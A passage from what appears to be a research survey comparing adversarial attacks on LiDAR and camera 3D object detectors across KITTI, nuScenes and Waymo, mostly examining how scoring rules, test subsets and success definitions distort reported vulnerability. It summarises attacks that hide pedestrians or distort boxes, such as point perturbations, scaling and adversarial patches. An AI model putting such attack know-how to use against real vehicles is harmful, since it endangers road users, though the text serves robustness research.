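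Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that added points easily disturb the detection of pedestrians and cyclists because they occupy few pillars. With pillars 20 cm wide, a person's box of 0.6 by 0.8 m covers about 12, while a car's box of 1.8 by 4 m covers about 180. The results for PillarNeSt fit this explanation, since it lost 54.8% of its AP for pedestrians and cyclists combined and 32.2% for cars when the attacker added points. However, the explanation does not fit PointPillars, which has the same kind of encoding but lost much more for cars.

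On KITTI, the same position error reduces IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If nothing else changes, a 4 m car can shift lengthwise by about 0.7 m before its IoU falls below 0.7, while a pedestrian's box 0.8 m long can shift by only about 0.27 m before its IoU falls below 0.5. This effect cannot explain the gap on nuScenes, where the distance limits are the same for every class.

The same absolute drop in AP is a larger relative drop when the clean AP is low. In Abraha and colleagues' nuScenes results, bicycles lost 9.8 points, slightly more than the 7.5 points cars lost. But bicycles started at 33.7% and cars at 84.5%, so the relative drops were 29.1% for bicycles and 8.9% for cars.

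However, low clean AP does not explain the overall pattern. Pedestrians had a clean AP of 83.0%, almost as high as cars, but still lost 26.3 points. Trailers had nearly the same clean AP as bicycles but lost only 3.2 points. These two comparisons are the best evidence in the study that something about small objects makes them more vulnerable.

Hau and colleagues suggest that detectors perform worse on cyclists partly because KITTI contains fewer labelled examples of them. This could help explain why the attacks reduced detection of cyclists more than of pedestrians, even though a person on a bicycle is larger than a person on foot. This could be tested directly by training the same detector on equal numbers of labelled cars, pedestrians and cyclists, then attacking each class.

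### Camera attacks on KITTI

Few camera studies on KITTI report results for pedestrians separately. Park and colleagues' 2021 image attack on AVOD was slightly more successful against pedestrians and cyclists than against vehicles, but it hid nearly all the objects in both groups, so the difference is weak evidence of which group is easier to hide. Tests with a small, fixed attack budget would be more informative.

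Other KITTI studies tested only vehicles. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021) placed adversarial objects on cars, and *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) measured only vehicle AP under attacks on cameras and LiDAR. In their 2020 LiDAR study, Sun and colleagues said they chose cars because AP for pedestrians and cyclists was "not yet satisfactory". In Abraha and colleagues' tests, CenterPoint detected pedestrians on nuScenes almost as well as cars, so that reason no longer applies to every detector.

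### Pedestrian research on other images

Research on adversarial patches that hide people from detectors often uses INRIA Person, a 2005 dataset with 614 training and 288 test images containing people. Of the 13 studies below on attacking or defending person detectors, 11 used INRIA Person, and none lists KITTI or nuScenes among its datasets.

- INRIA, in some cases with the researchers' own images: *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (2022), *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) and *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024).
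- INRIA and other public collections, most often COCO, a large set of everyday photographs: *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024), *BadPatch* (2024), *PBCAT* (2025), *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026).
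- Other driving data: *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) used infrared images from FLIR ADAS. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) attacked a detector trained on Gen1, a dataset from cameras that record changes in brightness, but tested it on pedestrians rendered from motion-capture data.

These studies are not a random sample, so they show that the practice is common but not how much of the field follows it.

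Even patch research about driving may include no recorded driving scenes. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained their patches on INRIA and tested them on COCO and Pascal VOC, which are both general photo collections. On COCO, their patch reduced the average mAP of three detectors to 28.3%, compared with 54.2% for a plain grey patch. This mAP covers all classes, so it does not show the effect on pedestrians. They also placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator but reported only example images from that test.

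*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) took its cars from driving videos and its people from COCO. It used only objects that were large, unobstructed and correctly detected by every model tested. Its COCO examples include people playing sports and people in black-and-white photographs.

A patch that works on images of large, nearby people may work less well on a distant pedestrian. *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* excluded every person whose box covered fewer than 4,096 pixels, which removed two thirds of the boxes in one of its training sets. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* filmed most of its subjects from 2 m away. KITTI's moderate set, however, includes partly hidden people little more than 25 pixels tall. A patch covering a third of such a person's height would be about 8 pixels tall, which leaves little room for a detailed pattern.

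Results can also differ between ordinary photo collections. *BadPatch* compared four patch methods, and all of them had success rates 2 to 15 percentage points lower on COCO than on INRIA. The difference could be larger on driving images, where people are often smaller and partly hidden.

It is unknown how much a patch worn on clothing would lower pedestrian AP on KITTI or nuScenes. The closest result comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested a printed patch on photographed pedestrians in 2023. They measured confidence in 30 altered nuScenes frames rather than AP over the dataset. A fuller test would put the same patch on every pedestrian in the nuScenes validation images, use a plain patch as a control, and report AP separately for pedestrians of different heights in the image.

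## The same attack on more than one dataset

Most results on KITTI and nuScenes come from different teams using different detectors and attacks, so comparing their scores reveals little about the datasets. Four studies ran an attack on more than one dataset. Abraha and colleagues (2025) used KITTI and nuScenes, and Lu and Radha (2023), in *ScAR*, used KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. Zhang and colleagues compared KITTI with Waymo, and Chandorkar and colleagues compared nuScenes with Waymo.

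| Study | Datasets | Held fixed | Changed with the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraha and colleagues | KITTI, nuScenes | design of the attack | detector, classes, scoring, sensor, training of the attack, size of the changes |
| Lu and Radha | KITTI, Waymo, nuScenes | detector design, attack, IoU threshold of 0.7 | sensor, number of training frames, range of object sizes |
| Zhang and colleagues | KITTI, Waymo | eight detector designs, attacks, distance limit for moved points | sensor, number of training frames, number of added points |
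| Chandorkar and colleagues | nuScenes, Waymo | four detector designs, five attacks, two class groups | sensor, number of training frames, usual scoring rule |

Of the four, only Lu and Radha's study kept the detector, the attack and the scoring rule the same on KITTI and nuScenes.

### Two detectors on two datasets

Abraha and colleagues' attack reduced SECOND's mAP by 8.28% on KITTI and CenterPoint's by 23.90% on nuScenes. They attribute the gap to nuScenes' ten classes, busier scenes and sparser point clouds, though they also mention that the detectors differed.

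The difference in classes explains little of the gap between the datasets. Barriers, a class KITTI lacks, account for a third of the AP points lost on nuScenes. But mean AP over only cars, pedestrians and bicycles still falls by 21.7% on nuScenes, compared with 9.2% for KITTI's three classes at moderate difficulty. The 23.90% drop is weighted by class frequency, but the unweighted drop is almost the same, at 24.0%.

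The size of the changes doesn't explain the gap either, because CenterPoint lost more from smaller changes. For objects 10 to 30 m away, the average change was equivalent to 0.9 to 2.6 cm on KITTI and 0.5 to 1.4 cm on nuScenes.

Differences in how the attack was trained are harder to rule out. The network that produces the changes was trained on 3,712 frames from KITTI and 28,130 from nuScenes, with a learning rate 20 times as high on KITTI, so it may have learned a better attack on nuScenes. But the KITTI attack was not unusually weak. When Zhang and colleagues used PGD to move points by up to 3 cm, SECOND lost only about 5% of its mAP.

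CenterPoint may also be more fragile than SECOND on any data. Running the same attack on SECOND with nuScenes and on CenterPoint with KITTI would show whether the larger loss comes from the detector or the dataset. Without those two runs, the gap between 8% and 24% is not evidence that the dataset affects the loss.

### Changing the size of objects

To attack a detector, Lu and Radha make an object larger or smaller, scaling its points and its true box together, and check whether the detector's box still fits. In all three datasets, most labelled boxes have a volume close to the average, so the training data contain few unusually large or small objects. An attacker can't shrink a real car by 20%, so the attack mainly tests how well a detector handles unfamiliar sizes.

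There are three versions, which differ in what the attacker knows. The model-aware attack can run the detector but has no access to its gradients. It tries a list of scales for each object and keeps the smallest change σ that makes the detector fail:

minimise |σ|, subject to IoU( f(x(1 + σ)), y ) < 0.7 and |σ| ≤ σ_M

Here x is the set of the object's points, f(x(1 + σ)) is the detector's box converted back to the original scale, y is the true box, and σ_M is the largest change allowed.

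The distribution-aware attack uses the dataset's size statistics but cannot run the detector. It looks for the smallest changes to a histogram of box sizes that produce a chosen Jensen-Shannon divergence φ, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. It then assigns each object a new size from the altered distribution, keeping the objects in the same order of size.

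The blind attack needs neither the detector nor the statistics, and scales every object by the same factor.

Each cell in the table shows SECOND's recall in per cent, first after ordinary training and then after training on rescaled objects. Lu and Radha rescaled the objects to spread their sizes evenly between 60% and 140% of the dataset's average.

| Attack | KITTI | Waymo | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
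| Blind, 20% smaller | 17.45 / 64.95 | 12.35 / 47.41 | 3.16 / 28.12 |
| Blind, 10% smaller | 60.54 / 66.32 | 41.00 / 45.69 | 24.49 / 27.14 |
| Blind, 10% larger | 69.67 / 72.15 | 43.83 / 49.91 | 30.21 / 31.13 |
| Blind, 20% larger | 48.64 / 74.08 | 31.15 / 50.39 | 14.96 / 32.74 |
| Distribution-aware, φ = 0.2 | 70.18 / 67.17 | 47.72 / 50.20 | 37.74 / 30.76 |
| Distribution-aware, φ = 0.6 | 22.40 / 66.34 | 12.94 / 27.17 | 5.96 / 29.69 |
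| Model-aware, up to 10% | 54.17 / 68.33 | 32.96 / 45.46 | 16.06 / 28.30 |
| Model-aware, up to 20% | 14.30 / 65.97 | 8.73 / 40.26 | 1.23 / 28.14 |

Geometry partly explains the sharp fall between 10% and 20%. If the detector ignores the change and draws a box of the old size in the right place, an object 10% larger in each dimension gives an IoU of 1/1.1³, or 0.75, which still passes. An object 20% larger gives an IoU of 0.58, which fails.

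SECOND always had its lowest recall on nuScenes, but this alone does not show that the attack did more damage there, because recall may already have been lower before the attack. Lu and Radha do not report clean recall, but for KITTI it can be calculated from their attack success rates. Enlarging every object by 20% succeeded in 36.53% of cases and left a recall of 48.64%. If the success rate covers only objects that SECOND found before the attack, clean recall was 48.64/(1 − 0.3653), or 76.6%, and nearly all the other settings give the same value.

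The paper reports no success rates for nuScenes or Waymo. But if mild attacks do not help the detector, its recall without an attack is at least as high as the highest recall in the table. On that assumption, enlarging objects by 20% removed at least 60% of SECOND's recall on nuScenes and at least 35% on Waymo, compared with 37% on KITTI.

Comparing two strengths of the same attack avoids the need for clean recall. When the blind attack's enlargement rose from 10% to 20%, SECOND's recall fell to 70% of its previous value on KITTI, 71% on Waymo and 50% on nuScenes. When the reduction rose from 10% to 20%, the figures were 29%, 30% and 13%. SECOND lost nearly the same share of its recall on KITTI and Waymo, and clearly more on nuScenes.

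This is better evidence of a dataset effect than Abraha and colleagues' results, and it agrees with them. Sato and colleagues also found that a PointPillars model trained on nuScenes was easier to fool by spoofing than one trained on KITTI, but their test had no run without false points for comparison.

The sparser nuScenes scans are a more likely cause of the result than a shortage of training data, because nuScenes has more than seven times as many training frames as KITTI. Sparser scans probably lead to less precise boxes, which need only a small additional error to fall below an IoU of 0.7. Even on KITTI, many boxes were close to that threshold. The model-aware attack with a 10% limit removed 29% of the detections there with an average size change of only 0.7%.

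Retraining on objects of varied sizes made nuScenes recall much steadier, at 31.13% with objects 10% larger and 32.74% with objects 20% larger. The extra sensitivity to size therefore depends on how the detector was trained and is not a fixed property of nuScenes scans. Recall was still far below the KITTI level, as expected if imprecise boxes are a separate problem. Retraining also lowered recall under the mildest distribution-aware attack, from 37.74% to 30.76% on nuScenes but only from 70.18% to 67.17% on KITTI.

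The comparison is limited because Lu and Radha do not specify which classes the recall covers, and the class mix could differ between datasets. The distribution-aware attack also depends on each dataset's own statistics, so the same φ can require different changes in size. On KITTI, a φ of 0.2 corresponded to an average change of 4.8%, but they do not give the equivalent for the other two datasets. The blind attack is therefore the fairest of the three attacks for comparing datasets.

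Lu and Radha ran a separate test with two other detectors, on KITTI only. Enlarging every object by 20% reduced PointPillars from 73.76% to 26.81% AP, SECOND from 74.97% to 19.42% and Part-A² from 76.86% to 25.69%. The attack reduced SECOND's AP by about three quarters but its recall by little more than a third. False positives from badly sized boxes lower AP but not recall, so comparing datasets by recall could show a different gap than comparing them by AP.

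### Does a denser point cloud help?

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Chandorkar and colleagues about whether dense point clouds make detectors more robust. Both used Waymo as their denser dataset. According to Zhang and colleagues, Waymo's point clouds have a higher resolution than KITTI's because Waymo combines one long-range LiDAR with four short-range ones and records the first two returns of each pulse.

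Zhang and colleagues found that detectors were generally more robust on Waymo than on KITTI, whether points were moved or removed, although the detectors ranked similarly on both datasets. With points moved by up to 10 cm, PDV kept 84.37% of its mAP on Waymo and 61.61% on KITTI. The researchers concluded that training on high-quality point clouds improves robustness.

Chandorkar and colleagues found the opposite for two of their four detectors. The table shows the relative percentage drops in AP, then in average confidence, for cars when the attacker moved points.

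| Detector | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 / 41.8 | 91.0 / 25.6 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 / 59.2 | 88.5 / 11.5 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 / 6.4 | 18.6 / 7.3 |
| PointPillars | 10.0 / 18.7 | 9.4 / 7.4 |

They concluded that density and robustness are largely unrelated, and argued that a dense point cloud gives an attacker more points to manipulate without changing the overall shape. However, the two pillar-based detectors lost almost the same share of AP on both datasets. If density itself were harmful, these detectors should have lost more on Waymo too.

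**Sensor resolution.** The nuScenes LiDAR has 32 beams and KITTI's has 64, so if Zhang and colleagues are right, robustness should be lowest on nuScenes and highest on Waymo. *ScAR* supports the nuScenes prediction but not the Waymo one, because SECOND was about equally sensitive to size on KITTI and Waymo. Beam counts can also be misleading, because many nuScenes detectors combine up to ten sweeps into a point cloud much denser than a single scan.

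More points in a voxel reduce the effect of random noise. If N points have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of s/√N. But PGD can move all N points in the same direction, and the mean then moves as far as each point does, whatever N is. Denser data could still help in other ways, for example by giving the detector clearer shapes to learn from.

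Chandorkar and colleagues also compared objects with different numbers of points within each dataset. For most combinations of detector and attack, objects with more points were harder to attack, which fits Zhang and colleagues' view better than Chandorkar and colleagues' own general conclusion. The exceptions were attacks that moved points against CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, and on Waymo, PillarNeSt was more vulnerable to these attacks when objects were denser. They counted the points after the attack, so an attack that adds or removes points also changes an object's density group. Objects with many points also tend to be large or close, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of density.

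**Training-set size.** Waymo has 158,361 training frames, about 43 times as many as the KITTI training split. More varied training data could make a detector more robust even if the sensors were identical, so Zhang and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the sensors. In *ScAR*, SECOND was trained on 15,796 Waymo frames, over four times as many as on KITTI, and was no less sensitive to changes in object size. This suggests that neither density nor a moderate increase in data protects against this kind of attack, but it does not show the same for other attacks. Training-set size cannot explain Chandorkar and colleagues' result, because Waymo also has far more training frames than nuScenes.

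KITTI and Waymo both normally match boxes by IoU, so scoring is unlikely to explain much of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found. The nuScenes rule penalizes badly drawn boxes less. If Chandorkar and colleagues used each dataset's usual rule, part of CenterPoint's greater loss on Waymo may come from stricter scoring.

The confidence figures support this explanation. The attack was designed to lower confidence, but FocalFormer3D's average confidence fell by only 11.5% on Waymo, compared with 59.2% on nuScenes, even though its loss of AP was more than twice as large on Waymo. The detector may have still reported cars confidently, but in boxes that no longer overlapped them enough. Or it may have missed most cars and stayed confident about the rest. Scoring the Waymo detections by centre distance would help to tell these apart.

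When moving points, Zhang and colleagues used the same distance limits and number of steps on KITTI and Waymo. When adding points, they added 164 on KITTI and 500 on Waymo, so those results are less comparable across the two datasets. Chandorkar and colleagues give their attack budgets only in an appendix.

An attack can be less effective on one dataset than on another even with the same budget. The reversed gradient steps that Zhang and colleagues used against voxel-based detectors suited KITTI's small default voxels. With voxels of 16 by 16 by 40 cm, SECOND kept 97.37% of its mAP on KITTI, compared with 70.80% with the default voxels. Detectors with larger voxels on Waymo could therefore appear more robust even if the data did not make them so. The removal attack avoids this problem because it involves no step direction, and it showed the same trend.

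Density therefore remains a plausible cause of the KITTI–Waymo gap, but neither study isolates it. A direct test would remove beams and second returns from Waymo scans, then train the same detector on the full and thinned versions of the same frames, with the same labels, voxel size and scoring. If the detector trained on thinned scans lost a larger share of its mAP under PGD, density would be the cause. Repeating the test with a tenth of the frames would show how much the amount of training data matters.

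### Attacks that transfer between datasets

An attacker may not know which dataset a target detector was trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by attacking KITTI-trained detectors with perturbations generated on Waymo-trained ones. Each source detector appears to have had the same design as its target. The table gives mAP ratios under PGD with a 10 cm limit. The last column gives the ratio for the most damaging of the seven attacks generated on other KITTI-trained detectors.

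| Target on KITTI | Direct attack | Made on Waymo-trained detector | Most damaging attack from another KITTI-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.80 | 84.03 | 49.77 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 80.24 | 54.62 | 58.47 |
| PDV | 61.61 | 66.34 | 59.69 |
| PointPillars | 7.28 | 90.69 | 80.48 |
| Part-A² | 75.11 | 64.10 | 52.59 |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80 | 78.12 | 50.65 |
| 3DSSD | 19.07 | 37.07 | 55.52 |
| PointRCNN | 14.44 | 40.60 | 56.67 |
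| Average | 47.29 | 64.45 | 57.98 |

On average, the detectors kept 64.45% of their mAP under the attack from Waymo, compared with 47.29% under the direct attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attack's effectiveness depends partly on the data behind it. But PointPillars alone accounts for more than half the difference. Without it, the averages are 60.70% and 53.01%, so a change of training data protected the other seven detectors much less than it protected all eight on average.

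PointPillars kept 90.69%, about as much as it kept under attacks made on different detectors, so its extreme weakness to direct attacks seems to depend on the exact trained weights. By contrast, the Waymo-trained sources did more damage to the two point-based detectors, 3DSSD and PointRCNN, than any other KITTI-trained detector did. For these two designs, knowing the architecture helped the attacker more than having the same training data.

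Voxel R-CNN and Part-A² are exceptions to the average, because the attack from Waymo damaged them more than the direct one did. The same was true with MI-FGM, which left Voxel R-CNN with 47.80% of its mAP when the attack came from Waymo and 92.20% when it was direct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models have inherent vulnerabilities that unrelated data can expose. A simpler explanation is that the direct attack was poor, since several attacks made on other KITTI-trained detectors were also more effective. Neither explains why SECOND, another voxel-based detector, kept 84.03% of its mAP under the attack from Waymo.

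These tests cover only transfer from Waymo to KITTI, and only attacks that move points. For camera detectors, the only comparable evidence here comes from Xie and colleagues' universal patch, which kept some of its effect when they transferred it from nuScenes to KITTI.

### Natural corruptions on both datasets

Natural corruptions are another way to look for a dataset effect, because the same simulated noise or weather can be applied to any recording without fitting it to a detector. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) corrupted the KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo validation sets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. They designed 27 corruptions, each with five levels of severity, but left out three for KITTI because its detectors normally use only a 90° front view and the dataset lacks the necessary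 location and time data for each frame.

The team tested 11 detectors on KITTI-C and 10 on nuScenes-C, but only two designs, PointPillars and the camera detector PGD-Det, appear in both groups. Comparing the two groups' averages would therefore mix differences between datasets with differences between detectors. A fair comparison would use only the two shared designs and the 24 shared corruptions, and score both datasets by the same rule.

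Dong and colleagues found that robustness to corruptions was closely related to clean accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship under attack. A dataset that produces more accurate detectors may therefore also make them cope better with noise and bad weather, without making them harder to attack.

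## How scoring rules and test subsets change the result

Attack results on KITTI and nuScenes are often not comparable, because a one-point drop in AP can mean different things on each. KITTI matches predicted boxes to ground truth by overlap, while nuScenes uses centre distance. Studies also differ in which frames and objects they count, and in how they define a successful attack.

### One error under two rules

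Suppose an attack pushes the predicted box of a car, 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, sideways by 0.4 m and changes nothing else. The predicted and true boxes then share a strip 1.2 m wide out of a combined 2.0 m:

IoU = (1.6 − 0.4) / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.60

An attack that shifts a car's predicted box 0.4 m from the true centre can reduce its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), to below 0.7. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, so it would count the box as a miss. nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, so the same box would still match at all four of its thresholds (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m). If the attack did this to every car in a perfect set of detections, car average precision (AP) would fall from 100% to zero on KITTI and stay at 100% on nuScenes.

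KITTI's IoU threshold for pedestrians is lower, at 0.5, but pedestrian boxes are much smaller. If a box is 0.8 m long and 0.6 m wide, the same push leaves 0.2 m of overlap across a combined width of 1.0 m, for an IoU of 0.20. This is again a miss on KITTI and a full match on nuScenes.

The table extends the calculation to other errors. Its figures are calculated from the two rules, not measured, assuming that the car is 1.5 m tall and that the rest of the box is correct in each row.

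| Error in the predicted box | IoU | KITTI | nuScenes distances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 0.2 m sideways | 0.78 | match | 4 of 4 |
| Car, 0.4 m sideways | 0.60 | miss | 4 of 4 |
| Car, 0.6 m forwards | 0.73 | match | 3 of 4 |
| Car, 1.2 m sideways | 0.14 | miss | 2 of 4 |
| Car, 0.3 m too high | 0.67 | miss | 4 of 4 |
| Car, turned by 90° | 0.26 | miss | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian, 0.1 m sideways | 0.71 | match | 4 of 4 |
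| Pedestrian, 0.4 m sideways | 0.20 | miss | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian, 0.7 m sideways | 0 | miss | 3 of 4 |

A box of width w can shift sideways by at most w(1 − t)/(1 + t) and still match at an IoU threshold of t, which is 28 cm for the car and 20 cm for the pedestrian. KITTI's rule is sometimes more lenient than nuScenes's, however. A car box 0.6 m too far forward passes on KITTI but fails at one of the four nuScenes distance thresholds.

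Detectors misplace boxes even without an attack. In the 2019 nuScenes test results, the average position error of matched boxes was 0.30 m for the best entry, 0.52 m for PointPillars and 0.74 m for MonoDIS. A further shift of 0.4 m would move many of these boxes past the 0.5 m or 1 m limit, so AP on nuScenes would fall somewhat in practice.

In 2019, Caesar and colleagues scored the same nuScenes detectors under two rules, KITTI's IoU thresholds and a centre distance of 2 m. Under the IoU rule, the camera detectors apparently had zero AP for pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be ranked on those classes. Under the distance rule, MonoDIS was clearly the best camera detector, and it beat both LiDAR detectors on bicycles. An attack cannot lower an AP of zero, so a test of these camera detectors under KITTI's rule would show no harm to pedestrian detection. No attack study seems to have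 scored the same attacked detections under both rules.

The difference matters most for localisation attacks. On nuScenes, such an attack has to move an accurate box by more than 0.5 m to lower AP at all, and by more than 4 m to make it a miss at every matching threshold. Changing the class makes the box a miss at every threshold without moving it. Xie and colleagues concluded that classification attacks on camera detectors do more damage than localisation attacks, and the nuScenes rule probably accounts for part of that result. Under their pixel attacks, DETR3D had an mAP of 8.0% when they targeted the class and 14.5% when they targeted the position. Its NDS was almost the same, at 17.0% and 17.1%, because NDS also counts errors in the matched boxes.

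The scoring rule also affects how severe physical attacks appear. Ju and colleagues' camouflage produced an average sideways shift of 0.52 m by the third frame. For the car above, that shift would give an IoU of 0.51, a clear miss on KITTI.

### Scores that remain after a detector has failed

Under AutoPGD, PETR had practically stopped working, with an mAP of 0.94%, but it kept an NDS of 8.8%. The separate error terms that Xie and colleagues report show where that score came from:

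NDS = (1/10) · [ 5 · 0.0094 + (0 + 0.3562 + 0.1251 + 0 + 0.3518) ] = 0.0047 + 0.0833 = 0.0880

The terms in the inner brackets stand for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, in that order. The position and velocity errors were above the cap of 1, so they add nothing to the score. About 95% of the score comes from the quality of the few boxes that still matched.

The table splits the AutoPGD results for all five detectors in the same way, in percentage points of NDS. (BEVDet's terms add up to slightly more than its published NDS; the other small differences come from rounding.)

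| Detector | NDS | mAP | Position | Size | Orientation | Velocity | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Det | 17.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0 | 6.2 |
| FCOS3D | 15.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| DETR3D | 13.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| PETR | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| BEVDet | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

Most of the remaining score comes from size and attributes, which a detector can largely predict from an object's class. In the 2019 baseline, Caesar and colleagues gave every PointPillars box the most common attribute of its class. The attribute error was still only 0.37, which added 6.3 points to the NDS even though PointPillars did not estimate attributes.

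A detector with an AP of zero can still earn points from the error terms in NDS. AP counts only the part of the precision-recall curve where both values are above 10%, while the error terms require 10% recall and set no minimum precision. A detector that finds 15% of the pedestrians among hundreds of false detections therefore scores zero AP for that class but gets credit for how accurately it estimates the size of those it found.

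The NDS that remains when a detector collapses makes the collapse look milder than it is. Under AutoPGD, PETR kept about 3% of its clean mAP but 24% of its clean NDS. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for this, because the remaining NDS differs between detectors and would be zero for a detector that found nothing.

KITTI's older AP formula also had a floor, because the first of its 11 recall levels was zero. Simonelli and colleagues pointed out in *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* that a detector returning a single correct box for the entire dataset would score 1/11, or 9.1%. The current 40 levels leave out zero, which removes this floor. A paper's year is not enough to tell which formula it used. *MonoSIM* (2022) still reported some results at 11 levels for comparison with an older detector.

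### Clean and attacked scores from different frames

Xie and colleagues took their clean scores from the full nuScenes validation set of 150 scenes, or about 6,000 frames, but their attacked scores from nuScenes-mini. The official mini release has 10 scenes (about 400 frames), including 2 for validation (about 80 frames). The paper does not give the size of its test set, but Xie and colleagues trained their universal patches on the mini training scenes and mention the mini validation set in an appendix, so the attacked scores probably come from about 80 frames.

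The published drops combine the effect of the attack with the difference between the two sets of frames. FCOS3D scored 32.1% mAP without the attack on the full set and 7.1% under attack on the subset, an mAP ratio of 22%. If its clean mAP on the subset were 25%, the ratio would be 28%. Calculating the true ratio requires a clean score on the same frames.

A gap of that size is realistic. TransFusion's clean mAP was 75.8% in Cheng and colleagues' tests on 375 selected nuScenes frames and 67.2% in Zhu and colleagues' study, although the two teams may have used different versions of the detector.

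Small subsets may also lack some classes. Recall for a class with no labelled objects cannot reach 10%, so under the nuScenes rules its AP is zero and its errors are 1. With three of the ten classes missing, a perfect detector would have an mAP of 70%. Some of Xie and colleagues' results are consistent with missing classes. After a single-step attack on localisation, DETR3D still had 21.0% mAP, but its average size error was 0.49. MonoDIS had a size error of 0.26 on the full test set in 2019. Three classes with an error of 1 and seven with 0.26 would average 0.48. However, the attack could have had the same effect by pushing some classes below 10% recall.

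AP is also less reliable for classes that are present but have few objects. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) attributes this problem to the way benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve. Comparing detectors on the same mini frames is safer than comparing against the clean scores, but small differences still mean little. Under the patch attack on classification, BEVDepth led FCOS3D by 0.8 NDS points, a lead that could easily reverse on two other scenes.

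### Which attempts the researchers keep

Cui and colleagues tested their adversarial traffic cone only in the 181 of 450 placements where all three detectors recognised the ordinary cone. These placements came from 86 scenes.

Some screening is necessary, because an attacker cannot hide a cone that the detector has missed. Using the same 181 placements for every detector also makes the comparison between detectors fairer. But the set then depends on the weakest detector, so adding a fourth detector that rarely recognises cones would shrink the set and could change the success rates of the other three. The results apply only to cones that are fairly easy to detect, and 60% of the placements did not meet that condition.

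Cui and colleagues' results incidentally show how much the choice of test placements affects the success rate. They compared their cone with two other 3D models of a cone, each time keeping only the placements in which the detector also recognised the other model. The same cone, with optimised colours and shape, therefore has three success rates against BEVFusion: 110 of 142 (77.5%), 134 of 166 (80.7%) and, with no second model, 148 of 180 (82.2%).

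Cui and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole scenes 10,000 times, which is better than resampling placements because the three placements in a scene share the same background. In one comparison, inserting the cone into all of BEVFusion's LiDAR sweeps instead of only the newest raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −4.6 to +13.3, so 86 scenes were not enough to show a difference.

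### Competing definitions of success

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied patches that hide pedestrians in camera images and proposed their own definition of attack success. The table compares it with three others.

| Study | One attempt | Left out beforehand | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, rooftop object | a car | cars with fewer than ten LiDAR points | the detector loses a box that had an IoU above 0.7 |
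| Chandorkar and colleagues | an object | objects missed on clean data | wrong class, or confidence below 0.15 |
| Cui and colleagues | a cone placement | placements where any detector gave the ordinary cone less than 0.3 | no cone within 1 m with a confidence of 0.3 or more |
| Cao and colleagues | an image | images with no person detected | at least one person whom no predicted box touches |

The confidence cut-off alone can decide whether an attack counts as a success. An attack that lowers the confidence in a cone from 0.35 to 0.20 succeeds under Cui and colleagues' definition but fails under Chandorkar and colleagues'. Chandorkar and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.15 because planning software usually accepts detections down to 0.10 or 0.15, so an object with a confidence of 0.18 would still influence the car. When they raised the cut-off to 0.25, the average success rate on their four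 detectors rose from 70.2% to 74.2% for attacks that move points and from 49.8% to 56.2% for attacks that add points.

Chandorkar and colleagues take the unchanged averages at a cut-off of 0.10 as support for their choice, but the detectors may have returned almost no boxes with a confidence between 0.10 and 0.15.

They also exclude objects that the detector missed on clean data, which the usual formula counts as successes:

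ASR = 1 − (objects found under attack) / (all labelled objects)

By this formula, a detector that finds 60% of objects on clean data has an ASR of 40% before anyone attacks it. Excluding the objects missed on clean data is right, but Chandorkar and colleagues' data do not show a large effect. On Waymo, their rate differed from the standard one by at most two percentage points at the 0.15 cut-off. Either the detectors missed very few objects on clean data, or the standard rate in that comparison already excluded the missed objects.

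Cao and colleagues object to the IoU threshold. In their examples, a patch often splits the box around a person into several small ones or shrinks it to the upper body. If these boxes have an IoU below 0.5, each counts as a false positive and the person counts as missed, so mAP can fall to nearly zero even though every person still has a box. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would brake anyway, and they count a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all.

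That is a sensible test of whether a person has disappeared from a 2D image, but it would be too strict for 3D detection, where a box in the wrong place can itself be dangerous. The success rate also counts whole images, and an attack succeeds on an image if it hides at least one person. If it hides each person with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it succeeds in 10% of images with one person and 65% of images with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Success rates from busy and quiet streets are therefore not comparable.

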